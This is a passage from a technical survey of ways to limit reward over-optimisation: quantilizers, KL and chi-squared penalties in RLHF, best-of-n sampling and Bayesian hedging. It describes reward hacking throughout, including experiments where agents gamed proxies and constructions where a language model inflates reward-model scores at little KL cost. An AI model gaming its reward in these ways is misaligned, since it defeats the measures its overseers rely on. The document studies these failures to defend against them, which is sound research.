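The agent explores until it has seen every state, then picks one at random from those with a displayed reward of at least δ and stays there. In the worst case, (1 − δ)N states qualify and m of them are really worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ, so the expected reward per step is at least

δ(1 − m/((1 − δ)N))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which limits the long-run regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². If one state in a thousand has a false reward, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step. Everitt and colleagues show that, under the same conditions, an agent that maximises the displayed reward can lose nearly everything, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the false rewards.

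Randomising helps because the false rewards tend to coincide with the states an optimiser prefers. It would gain nothing if they fell on random states. Everitt and colleagues compare randomising to shuffling a list before sorting it, which protects a sorting algorithm from inputs chosen to slow it down.

Their comparison with other kinds of randomness is less general than it looks, because the quantilizer's advantage comes from the choice of D. In their example, one action leads to an honest state worth almost 1, and many other actions lead to a false state that displays a reward of 1 but is worth 0. A softmax agent, which picks higher-scoring actions with higher probability, spends nearly all its time in the false state. The quantilizing agent ends up there only half the time, because it draws evenly from the two states. A quantilizer whose base distribution was even over the actions would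 do as badly as the softmax agent.

### Sampling from the top fraction

An agent can approximate a quantilizer by drawing about 1/q candidates from D and keeping the one with the highest score. With n candidates, the agent can take action a only if at least one of them is a, which has probability at most nD(a). So the density ratio is at most n and the expected cost is at most nk, the same bounds as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. These bounds hold for any rule that selects among the n candidates.

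The approximation has a lower average proxy score than the exact quantilizer. With five candidates, there is a 33 percent chance that none comes from the top fifth of D, and the agent then takes an action that the exact quantilizer would exclude. In the running example, the best of five scores 0.83 on average, against 0.90 for the 0.2-quantilizer, so the guarantee for the best of five is 0.73. Six candidates would raise it slightly, to 0.74.

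Drawing more candidates and choosing at random among the best of them closes most of the gap. If the agent draws 50 and picks one of the top ten at random, the density ratio is still at most 5, the average score is 0.89 and the guarantee is 0.79. An agent that knows the threshold can instead draw until a candidate exceeds it, which takes 1/q draws on average. This is the same as conditioning D on a score above the threshold. If the designers set the threshold too high, the agent draws from a smaller fraction of D than they intended, and the cost bound rises.

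Sampling becomes impractical when q is one in a billion, so the agent has to search or learn instead. One early proposal was to train a second system to bet on whether an action came from the agent or from D. An agent that exceeded its density ratio would lose bets, so training could push it back towards the limit. The guarantee would depend on how well the second system detects the excess, and would cover only costs that such a system could learn to recognise. LessWrong calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A reply in the comments on a Forethought newsletter about risk-averse AI systems also calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

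### Experiments

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments. Each quantilizer ranked human demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to copy them. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator that copied all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy. Two of the environments were Mountain Car, the task with the rightward-displacement proxy, and Video Pinball, the task with the trapped ball. In the third, Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle.

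| Environment | Demonstrations | Is the hidden term never positive? | Quantilizers against the proxy optimiser | Quantilizers against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | No | Better | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | No | Better | Clearly better only at q = 0.01 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Yes | Better | Somewhat worse |

The results cover five random seeds. In every environment the proxy optimiser gamed its objective: the car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. It was therefore easy to beat, and imitation beat it too. The comparison with imitation is more informative. Quantilizers did better than imitation only in Hopper, where the theorem gave them no guarantee. Carey attributes the Hopper result to the data, because demonstrations that leaned further forward were also better demonstrations,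 so the top hundredth came from better players.

Video Pinball was the only environment that met the theorem's condition on the hidden term, but it was a weak test of the theorem. Lowering q did not reliably raise even the proxy score, so the trained agents were not close to true quantilizers. One likely reason is that the top hundredth of 380 demonstrations is only about four games, which is very little data for training a deep network to play from images. The paper also leaves some details unclear. It gives the range of q as 0.125 to 0.5 in one place but reports results for 0.1 and 0.01 in another, and the Hopper demonstrations by its two contributors add up to 3,735.

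Quantilizing is more convenient with language models, because drawing many responses from D is easy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and a reward model picks one. This is the sampling approximation to a quantilizer, with the original model as D. They describe how the true reward first rises with n and then falls, as the selected responses' scores increasingly reflect errors in the reward model. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses responses with both a proxy and a true score to find the n at which the true reward peaks. In their experiments, this reduced reward hacking with little extra computation.

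HedgeTune thus chooses the counterpart of q by measuring true reward, without assuming a value for k. It loses the worst-case guarantee, since the scored responses may not include rare disasters. It also relies on a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. This is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top tenth of a percent, and 0 for the rest. The expected true reward is 0.40 with one response and 0.61 with three, falls to about 0.05 with 45, and climbs back to 0.63 with 1,000. A single peak may well be typical of real reward models, but it needs checking in each case.

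### Is a quantilizer just a weaker optimiser?

One critic in the forum discussion argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser that can use only log₂(1/q) bits to specify its strategy, or about 20 bits when q is one in a million. If D favours strategies with short descriptions, any strategy that takes n bits to describe makes up at least about 2⁻ⁿ of D, so a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ scores at least as well as the best of these strategies. Conversely, a list of about 2ⁿ pseudorandom draws from D almost certainly contains a strategy from the top 2⁻ⁿ. An optimiser can specify that strategy's position in the list with about n bits and so match the quantilizer. The critic concluded that quantilizers are no safer than an AI with a restricted output channel, which MIRI's researchers already considered inadequate.

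Both halves compare proxy scores, whereas the quantilizer's guarantee is about hidden cost. If the limited optimiser must choose from fresh random draws from D, it is using best-of-n sampling and the same cost bound applies. But an optimiser that may use any short description can choose actions that are very rare under D. For example, a 20-bit code might stand for an action that people take once in a trillion decisions. If that action has the highest score, the optimiser takes it every time, which gives a density ratio of a trillion, compared with at most about a million for the corresponding quantilizer.

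The objection holds if D consists of random short programs, because dangerous programs then have a substantial probability under D. The average cost k is therefore large, and the quantilizer has no useful guarantee. The objection is also a fair reason to be wary of small values of q, because 20 bits of selection can be a lot.

Stuart Armstrong raised a different worry, that the top fraction may consist mostly of bad actions. This happens if a high proxy score requires a bad action, or if q is so small that only the bad actions in the tail remain. A larger q might then include too many mediocre actions.

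The bound on the average cost limits this effect. If the top fraction q has an average cost of x, it alone contributes qx to the average under D, so x cannot exceed k/q. In the earlier case, the top hundredth of the actions each cost 1, so k = 0.01. A 0.01-quantilizer then always takes a costly action, and its expected true value is −0.005. With the q given by the formula, about 0.14, the expected true value is 0.86. Armstrong's worry is therefore a reason to choose q with k in mind, and it applies fully when nobody knows k.

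Armstrong also suggested choosing among actions whose scores are within some percentage of the maximum, which would exclude the mediocre ones. That rule does not preserve the density limit, because D may give the near-maximal actions almost no probability. His other suggestion, which fits the theory better, is for the designers to cap the proxy, for instance at the value of making one paperclip, and give the agent the equipment to reach the cap by ordinary means. Many safe strategies would then tie for the top score. Under Taylor's rule for ties, if a tenth of the strategies drawn from D reach the cap, even a very small q raises the expected cost by a factor of at most ten.

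## Penalising distance from a trusted distribution

A quantilizer obeys a fixed limit on how much more often it takes any action than D does. An alternative is to let the agent choose any strategy but subtract a penalty that grows as S moves away from D. Developers of language models commonly do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start from a base model, which serves as D, and fit a reward model, which serves as U, to people's judgements of its responses. They then train the model to maximise

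E_S[U] − β·KL(S‖D)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the coefficient β sets the price of departing from the base model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, say the penalty's main purpose is to limit the consequences of errors in the reward model, by keeping the trained model close to the responses on which the reward model learned. Whether it does so depends on how the penalty measures distance and on how large the rare errors are.

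### Two measures of distance

Write L(a) for the density ratio S(a)/D(a). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the actions the agent takes:

KL(S‖D) = Σ S(a) ln L(a)

The chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1. Equivalently, it is the variance of the ratio under D:

χ²(S‖D) = Σ S(a)L(a) − 1 = Σ D(a)(L(a) − 1)²

The KL and chi-squared divergences from D are both zero when the agent imitates D and infinite when it takes an action that D never takes. A 0.1-quantilizer without ties is 10 times as likely as D to take each of the actions it selects from, so its KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is 9.

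Because of the logarithm, KL divergence only lightly penalises large increases in the probability of rare actions. Suppose D takes some dangerous action once in a billion decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 has a KL divergence from D of 1 nat and a chi-squared divergence of 1.7, and it takes the dangerous action at most 2.7 times in a billion. A different strategy with the same chi-squared divergence could take it about 4 times in 100,000, and one with the same KL divergence could take it 6 percent of the time.

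### From a bound on cost to a penalty

Suppose again that the hidden cost C is never negative. Its expected value under S equals E_D[L·C], and Hölder's inequality limits the average of such a product. For any p and p′ with 1/p + 1/p′ = 1,

E_S[C] ≤ (E_D[C^p])^(1/p) · (E_D[L^p′])^(1/p′)

The first factor depends on the cost under the trusted distribution, and the designers have to bound it. The second depends only on the strategy, so the agent can control it. The extreme values of p give two familiar policies. As p tends to infinity, the first factor becomes the largest cost c and the second becomes the average of L under D, which is 1. The penalty is then the same for every strategy, so the agent should maximise. At p = 1, the first factor is the mean cost k and the second is the largest density ratio, which leads to the quantilizer.

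At p = 2, the designers bound the root-mean-square cost, s = √E_D[C²], and the inequality becomes

E_S[C] ≤ s·√(1 + χ²(S‖D))

To find the strategy with the highest guarantee, consider adding a little probability to action a. This raises the expected proxy score at a rate of U(a) and the penalty at a rate of s·L(a)/√(1 + χ²). At the best strategy, the difference between the two rates has the same value v for every action in use. Therefore

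L(a) = (U(a) − v)·√(1 + χ²)/s where U(a) > v, and L(a) = 0 elsewhere

The density ratio is zero up to the score v and then rises linearly. Averaging the difference between the rates over S also shows that v is the guarantee.

In the running example, squaring this formula and averaging under D gives (1 − v)³/3 = s². A root-mean-square cost of 0.05 therefore gives a guarantee of 0.80, with an expected proxy score of 0.93 and an expected cost of at most 0.13. For a general p, the density ratio is similarly proportional to (U(a) − v)^(p−1) above the threshold. The ratio is flat for the quantilizer and steepens as p rises, until nearly all the probability is on the top action.

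The KL penalty needs a stronger assumption, a bound on an exponential moment: E_D[e^(θC)] ≤ M for some θ above zero. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives

E_S[C] ≤ (KL(S‖D) + ln M)/θ

To prove it, rewrite the average of e^(θC) under D as an average of e^(θC − ln L) under S, leaving out any actions the agent never takes. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so ln M ≥ θE_S[C] − KL(S‖D). The agent should therefore maximise E_S[U] − KL(S‖D)/θ, which is the RLHF objective with β = 1/θ. The solution is

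S(a) = D(a)e^(U(a)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra β of proxy score multiplies the density ratio by e, or about 2.7. The formula also gives β a meaning that is easy to miss when developers tune it by trial and error: a weaker penalty relies on a bound for a larger θ, and therefore on rarer large costs.

The table compares five strategies in the running example. Each bound is set so that the best guarantee under it is 0.80. The chi-squared strategy is the one just derived, and the KL strategy has β = 0.05.

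| Strategy | Mean cost ≤ 0.02 | Root-mean-square cost ≤ 0.05 | E_D[e^(20C)] ≤ 3.5 | Largest cost ≤ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Chi-squared | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| KL | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Maximiser | None | None | None | 0.80 |

Under the two middle assumptions, the three intermediate strategies are nearly interchangeable, so the choice of strength matters more than the choice of penalty. The exception is the KL strategy when the designers know only the mean. It takes the top actions 20 times as often as D does, whereas the quantilizer takes them 5 times as often, and an adversary can put all the cost on those actions. The gap would be wider if the proxy had rare, very high scores, because the KL strategy's density ratio grows exponentially with the score.

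### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as U = V + X, where X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−θx). The exponential moment is then infinite for every θ above zero, so the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives no finite bound.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the protection fails if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model. Some strategies then have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. To construct one, they choose a constant c and a large threshold t, and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This raises the average reward by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times the logarithm of one over the original probability, which goes to zero as t grows because the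 tail is heavy. A second theorem extends the result to models that write one token at a time, provided the reward depends only on the finished text.

For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under D, for x of at least 1, and is independent of the true value. An agent that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent gains about 15 in expected proxy reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead draws errors above a million once in 100,000 decisions, it gains the same amount with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Neither strategy changes the expected true value. The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the first strategy and 100 million for the second, so a chi-squared penalty with a sensible coefficient would rule out both.

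A chi-squared penalty has the same weakness when the tail is heavier. If the error exceeded x with probability 1/x^1.5, the first strategy would have a chi-squared divergence of about 3 and the second only about 0.1. Yet the second would have the higher maximum density ratio, about 10,000 compared with 300. For costs whose tail falls as 1/x^α, the KL guarantee fails for every α, the chi-squared guarantee holds only if α is above 2, and the quantilizer's holds only if α is above 1.

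The paper calls a very high proxy reward with no gain in true value "catastrophic Goodhart". The term is slightly misleading, because the agent in the theorem ends up about as good as the base model, which is disappointing but not a disaster. A worse case arises when the proxy is bounded and V has a long tail of very bad outcomes. A strategy with a tiny KL divergence can then have an arbitrarily low expected V, with no sign of this in its proxy reward.

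Kwa and colleagues suggest a bounded or light-tailed reward function as a remedy. Bounding U does give a guarantee for an agent with a KL penalty. If the scores span a range R, the density ratio of the best strategy cannot exceed e^(R/β), so its expected cost is at most k·e^(R/β), where k is the mean cost under the trusted distribution. This guarantee is usually very weak. With R/β = 20, it allows an expected cost of nearly 500 million times k. Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose clipped reward gives it no incentive to prefer a large loss to an enormous one.

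### When the errors are light-tailed

The corresponding positive result assumes that X and V are independent and light-tailed, and that V has no upper limit. The expected true value of the best strategy then grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The factor e^(U/β) splits into e^(X/β) and e^(V/β), and because X and V are independent, training favours high true value exactly as it would if the proxy contained no error. The theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than the paper's definition of light tails. If V has an exponential tail, E_D[e^(V/β)] is infinite once β is small enough, and no best strategy exists. Normal distributions avoid this problem.

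Independence is the harder condition to meet. Kwa and colleagues show why it matters with an example in which the true value V has a standard normal distribution and the error has a mean of zero whatever V is. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They select only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer with a very small q does. As the threshold rises, the expected true value tends to 1, not to zero as they say, because among the responses with errors, those with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass. They are still right that the true value stops rising even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased. With independent normal errors, it would rise indefinitely.

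Both results describe the best or most deceptive strategies, which training may never find. An agent that learns from its own samples has to produce a one-in-a-billion response before it can reinforce that response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a related limit for a simplified language model whose reward is always correct. When the base model does no better than random guessing on a prompt, the number of attempts needed to train on the final answer alone can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Some of the KL penalty's apparent protection may therefore come from the difficulty of finding rare responses, and a better search method would remove that protection. Kwa and colleagues likewise conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

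### Correlated proxies and chi-squared

The chi-squared penalty can also be derived from correlation. Suppose that U and V have a correlation of r under D. Let g be the agent's gain in expected proxy reward over the imitator, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under D, and let h be the corresponding gain in true reward. *Correlated Proxies* proves that

h ≥ (g − √(1 − r²)·√χ²)/r

The proof uses the p = 2 inequality again. With both rewards standardised under D, the difference between the proxy and r times the true reward has mean zero and variance 1 − r². Moving from D to S can shift the mean of this difference by at most its standard deviation under D times √χ².

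Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace this with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have the given correlation:

h ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

The true reward consists of a part that follows the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it. Raising the proxy by g accounts for part of the agent's departure from D, so only the remainder can lower the uncorrelated part.

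In the first section's example with a cost of 1 on the top hundredth of the actions, the correlation is about 0.94. For the 0.2-quantilizer, the first bound guarantees an expected V of 0.71 and the exact one guarantees 0.72, while the quantilizer's actual expected V is 0.85. Neither bound guarantees an improvement on the imitator unless g exceeds √(1 − r²)·√χ², which for quantilizers in this example requires a q of at least about 0.04. *Correlated Proxies* also constructs problems in which some strategy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive, so designers would have no guarantee that departing from D helps.

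*Correlated Proxies* tests the penalties in five environments, including traffic control, a pandemic simulation and insulin dosing. In the RLHF environment, the proxy is a small reward model and the true reward is a larger one. In the four environments with many steps, the penalties below compare how often the agent and the base policy visit each state and take each action there. The figures are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better.

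| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used. Chi-squared did better in every row, but in RLHF its lead of 0.13 is smaller than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27. When the penalties compared only the states visited, KL did better in traffic control and in the pandemic simulation. Each figure uses the coefficient that gave the highest true reward. Designers could not identify that coefficient in practice, so it is more useful to them that chi-squared tended to work well over a wider range of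 coefficients.

Liu and colleagues compare their exact objective with the chi-squared method from *Correlated Proxies* in the same kinds of environment. Their policies had better worst-case rewards and similar true rewards. They also found that agents trained with the earlier method still visited some states and actions that the base policy never visits, because the neural network that estimates the density ratio had too few updates to learn it accurately. Training the network more reduced these visits. In two environments the network detected no such visits for any policy, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed them. They excluded trajectories with detected visits from the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately, so the scores do not cover the cases where an adversary could do unlimited damage. They also have no principled way to choose r.

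### Best-of-n sampling under a mean-square bound

Best-of-n sampling has no explicit penalty, but the number of candidates caps the density ratio at n. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse it assuming that the reward model has mean-square error ε² on the base model's responses. They measure regret against a chosen comparison strategy. The important property of that strategy is its coverage, the average density ratio over its own responses, which equals 1 + χ².

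As in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, errors in the reward model make some regret unavoidable in the worst case, however many samples the agent draws. Here that regret is at least ε/4 times the square root of the coverage, which is 0.025 when ε = 0.01 and the coverage is 100.

With best-of-n, drawing more candidates reduces the chance of missing a good response but increases exposure to error. The average density ratio is at most n, so by the p = 2 inequality the expected error is at most ε√n. Balancing the two effects gives regret proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n does better in general. A strategy with a chi-squared penalty achieves regret proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.001 gives a regret of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the chi-squared strategy.

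Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, approximately samples from the chi-squared strategy without retraining the model. It draws candidates from the base model to estimate the threshold score, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. The coefficient of the penalty determines how far the agent departs from the base model, and extra candidates only make the approximation more accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, whereas the algorithm's did not fall.

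The chi-squared strategy's theoretical advantage over best-of-n is largest when the comparison strategy has a moderate average density ratio but an enormous ratio on a few responses. If the largest ratio is also moderate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n also has regret proportional to ε, up to a logarithmic factor. In the running example with a root-mean-square cost of 0.05, the best choice is n = 14, which has a guarantee of 0.799, compared with 0.804 for the chi-squared strategy.

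### Over-optimisation in experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton had a language model optimise a learned reward model and scored the results with a separate reward model that stood in for the truth. The results showed the standard pattern, in which the proxy reward keeps rising as optimisation continues while the true reward peaks and then falls.

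Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, reproduced this over-optimisation on a small scale with an exact true reward. Each of their 60 tasks hides a program made from six possible operations, and a candidate's true reward is the fraction of eight test points on which its output matches the hidden program's. The proxy is a simple regression that predicts this reward from the program's length and short sequences of operations, without running the program. A random candidate scored 0.079. Running 2,048 candidates and choosing the best raised the true reward to 0.83. When the proxy was used to choose instead, the true reward peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Over-optimisation removed nearly all the gain, but the result was no worse than a random candidate.

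In a larger set of about ten billion programs, the true reward levelled off instead of declining. Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model, however, cut the true reward by 90 percent while the proxy kept rising. When Reddy M and Karmakar refitted the reward model with execution results for a tenth of the data, the final true reward was six times as high.

They also show that if the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal with correlation ρ, the gain in true reward from best-of-n would be ρ times the gain from selecting on the true reward itself. It would rise more slowly but never fall, so a decline shows that the errors have more structure than this model allows. The formula also predicted their experimental results badly. One proxy with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of the possible true reward at n = 4,096, while language models acting as judges achieved 0.74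 at n = 32 with a correlation of just 0.12. Selection depends on how well the proxy ranks the top candidates, which overall correlation does not measure.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. The first claim is right if the designers know only the proxy, since the same proxy scores are compatible with different hidden costs. But a guarantee requires an upper limit on k, s or M, not knowledge of that point, and the resulting strategy may stop well before the true reward would have peaked.

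### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were close to a normal distribution. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

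They also used an automated search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best sequence was so improbable under the base model that using it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. With the same divergence, a quantilizer could draw from the top 0.0002 percent of the base model's responses and gain far more reward. So the search found no way to exploit a heavy tail with little KL divergence, although it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

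This is fairly good evidence that those two reward models have light-tailed scores on ordinary text, but much weaker evidence that the KL penalty is adequate, because the scores are values of U, while the theorems are about the error. Kwa and colleagues consider light-tailed scores a strong sign of light-tailed errors, but a rare response with an ordinary score could still do very great harm that its score doesn't reflect. A sample of 16,000 texts is also unlikely to include any from the top two-millionths of the distribution.

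The experiments also suggest that light tails alone do not prevent over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found is probably due to dependence between error and true value, though they do not rule out heavier tails in that study's reward models. The Hölder and Donsker–Varadhan bounds hold under any such dependence, but the designers have to bound the moments of the cost itself. For a KL penalty with β = 0.05, a single response with a hidden cost of 1 adds e^20, or about 485 million, times its probability to the exponential moment. Even if the base model writes that response once in a million attempts, it adds 485 to a moment that the earlier table limited to 3.5. The same response adds one millionth to the mean cost and at most a thousandth to the root-mean-square cost.

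## Using a probability distribution over objectives

Every policy so far is designed for the worst hidden term that some bound allows. A Bayesian would object that this ignores information, because designers usually think some hidden terms are far more likely than others and can express this as a probability distribution over V. If the distribution captures all their uncertainty, the agent should maximise the expected value of V, and a separate guarantee adds nothing.

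### The case for maximising expected V

Suppose the agent has some data, such as the proxy scores and people's reactions to earlier mistakes. Let W(a) be the expected value of V(a) given that data, and let â be the action with the highest W. Under the distribution, no strategy has a higher expected true value than choosing â. This includes strategies that choose actions at random, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The agent's forecast for â is also right on average under the distribution, since the forecast W(â) is the expected true value of â.

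Unadjusted estimates lack this second property, a failure known as the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The earlier case of equally good actions with uniformly distributed errors was an example. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook version in which the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by about 0.85 on average with three options and by about 2 with 30. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) points out that the general result follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

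Smith and Winkler's remedy is to state a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the errors, then rank the options by their expected value given the estimates. If both distributions are normal, with variances τ² and σ², this multiplies each estimate's distance from the prior mean by τ²/(τ² + σ²). With equal variances and a prior mean of 0, an estimate of 2 becomes 1.

The optimizer's curse can cause bad decisions as well as over-optimistic forecasts when some estimates are more reliable than others. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse lies only in the forecasts, which is true when all the estimates are equally reliable, because correcting them then leaves their order unchanged. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example of a bad decision with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins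 and its label is exact. The others hold 45 each, but their labels add the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the highest label was 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have taken a box with 45 coins. A Bayesian who knew how the labels worked and roughly how many coins to expect would have chosen the box with 50.

The argument requires the whole distribution. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warn that acting on the single most likely model brings the disappointment back. The argument also depends on the prior. Grünwald's *The E-Posterior* (2023) says that a main attraction of Bayesian inference is that one distribution can be used for every decision and every loss function, but that this works only if the prior truly describes one's beliefs.

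### Treating a patch as an example

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) applies this reasoning to objectives. In its example, a robot in a grid world has to reach a flag and loses 1 point for every turn it takes. The designers notice that its shortest route would take it over a baby, so they add a penalty of 100 points for running over the baby. The robot then avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which the designers also valued but had left out of the objective.

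Armstrong's solution has the robot treat the penalty as an example of a wider class of things to avoid. Suppose it has learned that people value about one in six unfamiliar objects, each a tenth as much as the baby. Crushing an unknown object then carries an expected penalty of 10/6, or about 1.7 points, so going round it is worth one extra turn but not two. The robot behaves much more cautiously even though nobody has told it which objects matter.

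People may underestimate how much they have left out. In Armstrong's example, they value one in three of the objects but first say one in twelve, then one in nine, and finally one in six. A robot that has seen these corrections can infer that the latest figure is still too low and use one in three instead. The expected loss from crushing an object is then 3.3 points, which justifies a detour of three turns. Armstrong concludes that if the agent accounts properly for all our uncertainty, no Goodhart problem remains.

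The robot can make this inference only because its model includes the proportion of valued objects. Wei Dai asked in the comments what would happen if the designers had wrongly been certain that some harmful kind of computation had zero value. Bayesian updating never raises a probability of zero, so no later evidence would correct the mistake. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was still underdeveloped. The essay acknowledges that humans may have uncertainty that the agent's model cannot include.

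### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the regressional form of Goodhart's law. His first objection is that a weighted average of imperfect objectives is itself an imperfect objective. The Bayesian agent maximises such an average, W, which has its own hidden term, V − W. A good distribution may make this term smaller than V − U, but a powerful optimiser will still look for actions where the term is very negative.

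A Bayesian would answer that W already allows for such errors. That is true if V is a draw from the distribution, and a weaker condition, realizability, is often enough for a learning agent to approach the truth as data accumulate. Without realizability, learning can fail permanently. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent believes that it lands heads either 25 or 75 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 75 percent hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten heads would be unremarkable, but it would give odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. More tosses do not help, because the odds keep swinging between the two hypotheses.

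This example also shows how updating differs from calibration. An agent is calibrated if its predictions match what happens on average, so that no systematic correction would improve them. The Bayesian agent keeps predicting heads with a probability near 75 or 25 percent, although half the tosses land heads whichever it predicts. A calibrated learner would correct its predictions to 50 percent, even if it had no hypothesis to explain the discrepancy.

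Such corrections can change decisions. Demski imagines an agent whose estimates above 0.99 are usually inflated, with the true values averaging 0.5. Once the agent learns this, it prefers an action estimated at 0.989 to one estimated above 0.99. But it has to see many inflated estimates before it can correct them, so calibration corrects common errors and does little about the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

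*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case of this kind. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomised treatments, and the researchers evaluate the chosen policy on data not used to select it. But the model is wrong in a region with little data, and optimisation moves the policy into that region. The predicted benefit can be arbitrarily large while the actual benefit is zero.

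### How weakly a mixture hedges

An agent that maximises the weighted average of its candidate objectives may sacrifice the true objective even when it is among them. Suppose the agent gives the true objective a weight of 0.4 and two wrong ones 0.3 each, and every objective rates options from 0 to 1. The agent then prefers an option rated 0 on the true objective and 1 on both wrong ones, which averages 0.6, to an option rated 1 on the true objective and 0 on the others, which averages 0.4.

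| Option | True objective (0.4) | First wrong objective (0.3) | Second wrong objective (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves both wrong objectives | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Serves only the true objective | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Compromise | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The agent chooses the first option, even though it is worthless under the most likely objective and a reasonable compromise is available. The weights set the rate at which the agent trades one objective against another, but they do not guarantee that each objective is partly satisfied.

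Demski estimates that the true objective needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. This is correct on a scale from 0 to 1 if some option is worth 1 to the true objective. With a weight of w, that option has an expected value of at least w, so the winner must have at least as much. The wrong objectives can contribute at most 1 − w to the winner's total. Its true value is therefore at least

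(w − (1 − w))/w = 2 − 1/w

For w = 0.9 this guarantees 0.89, for w = 0.6 only 0.33, and for w = 0.5 or less nothing.

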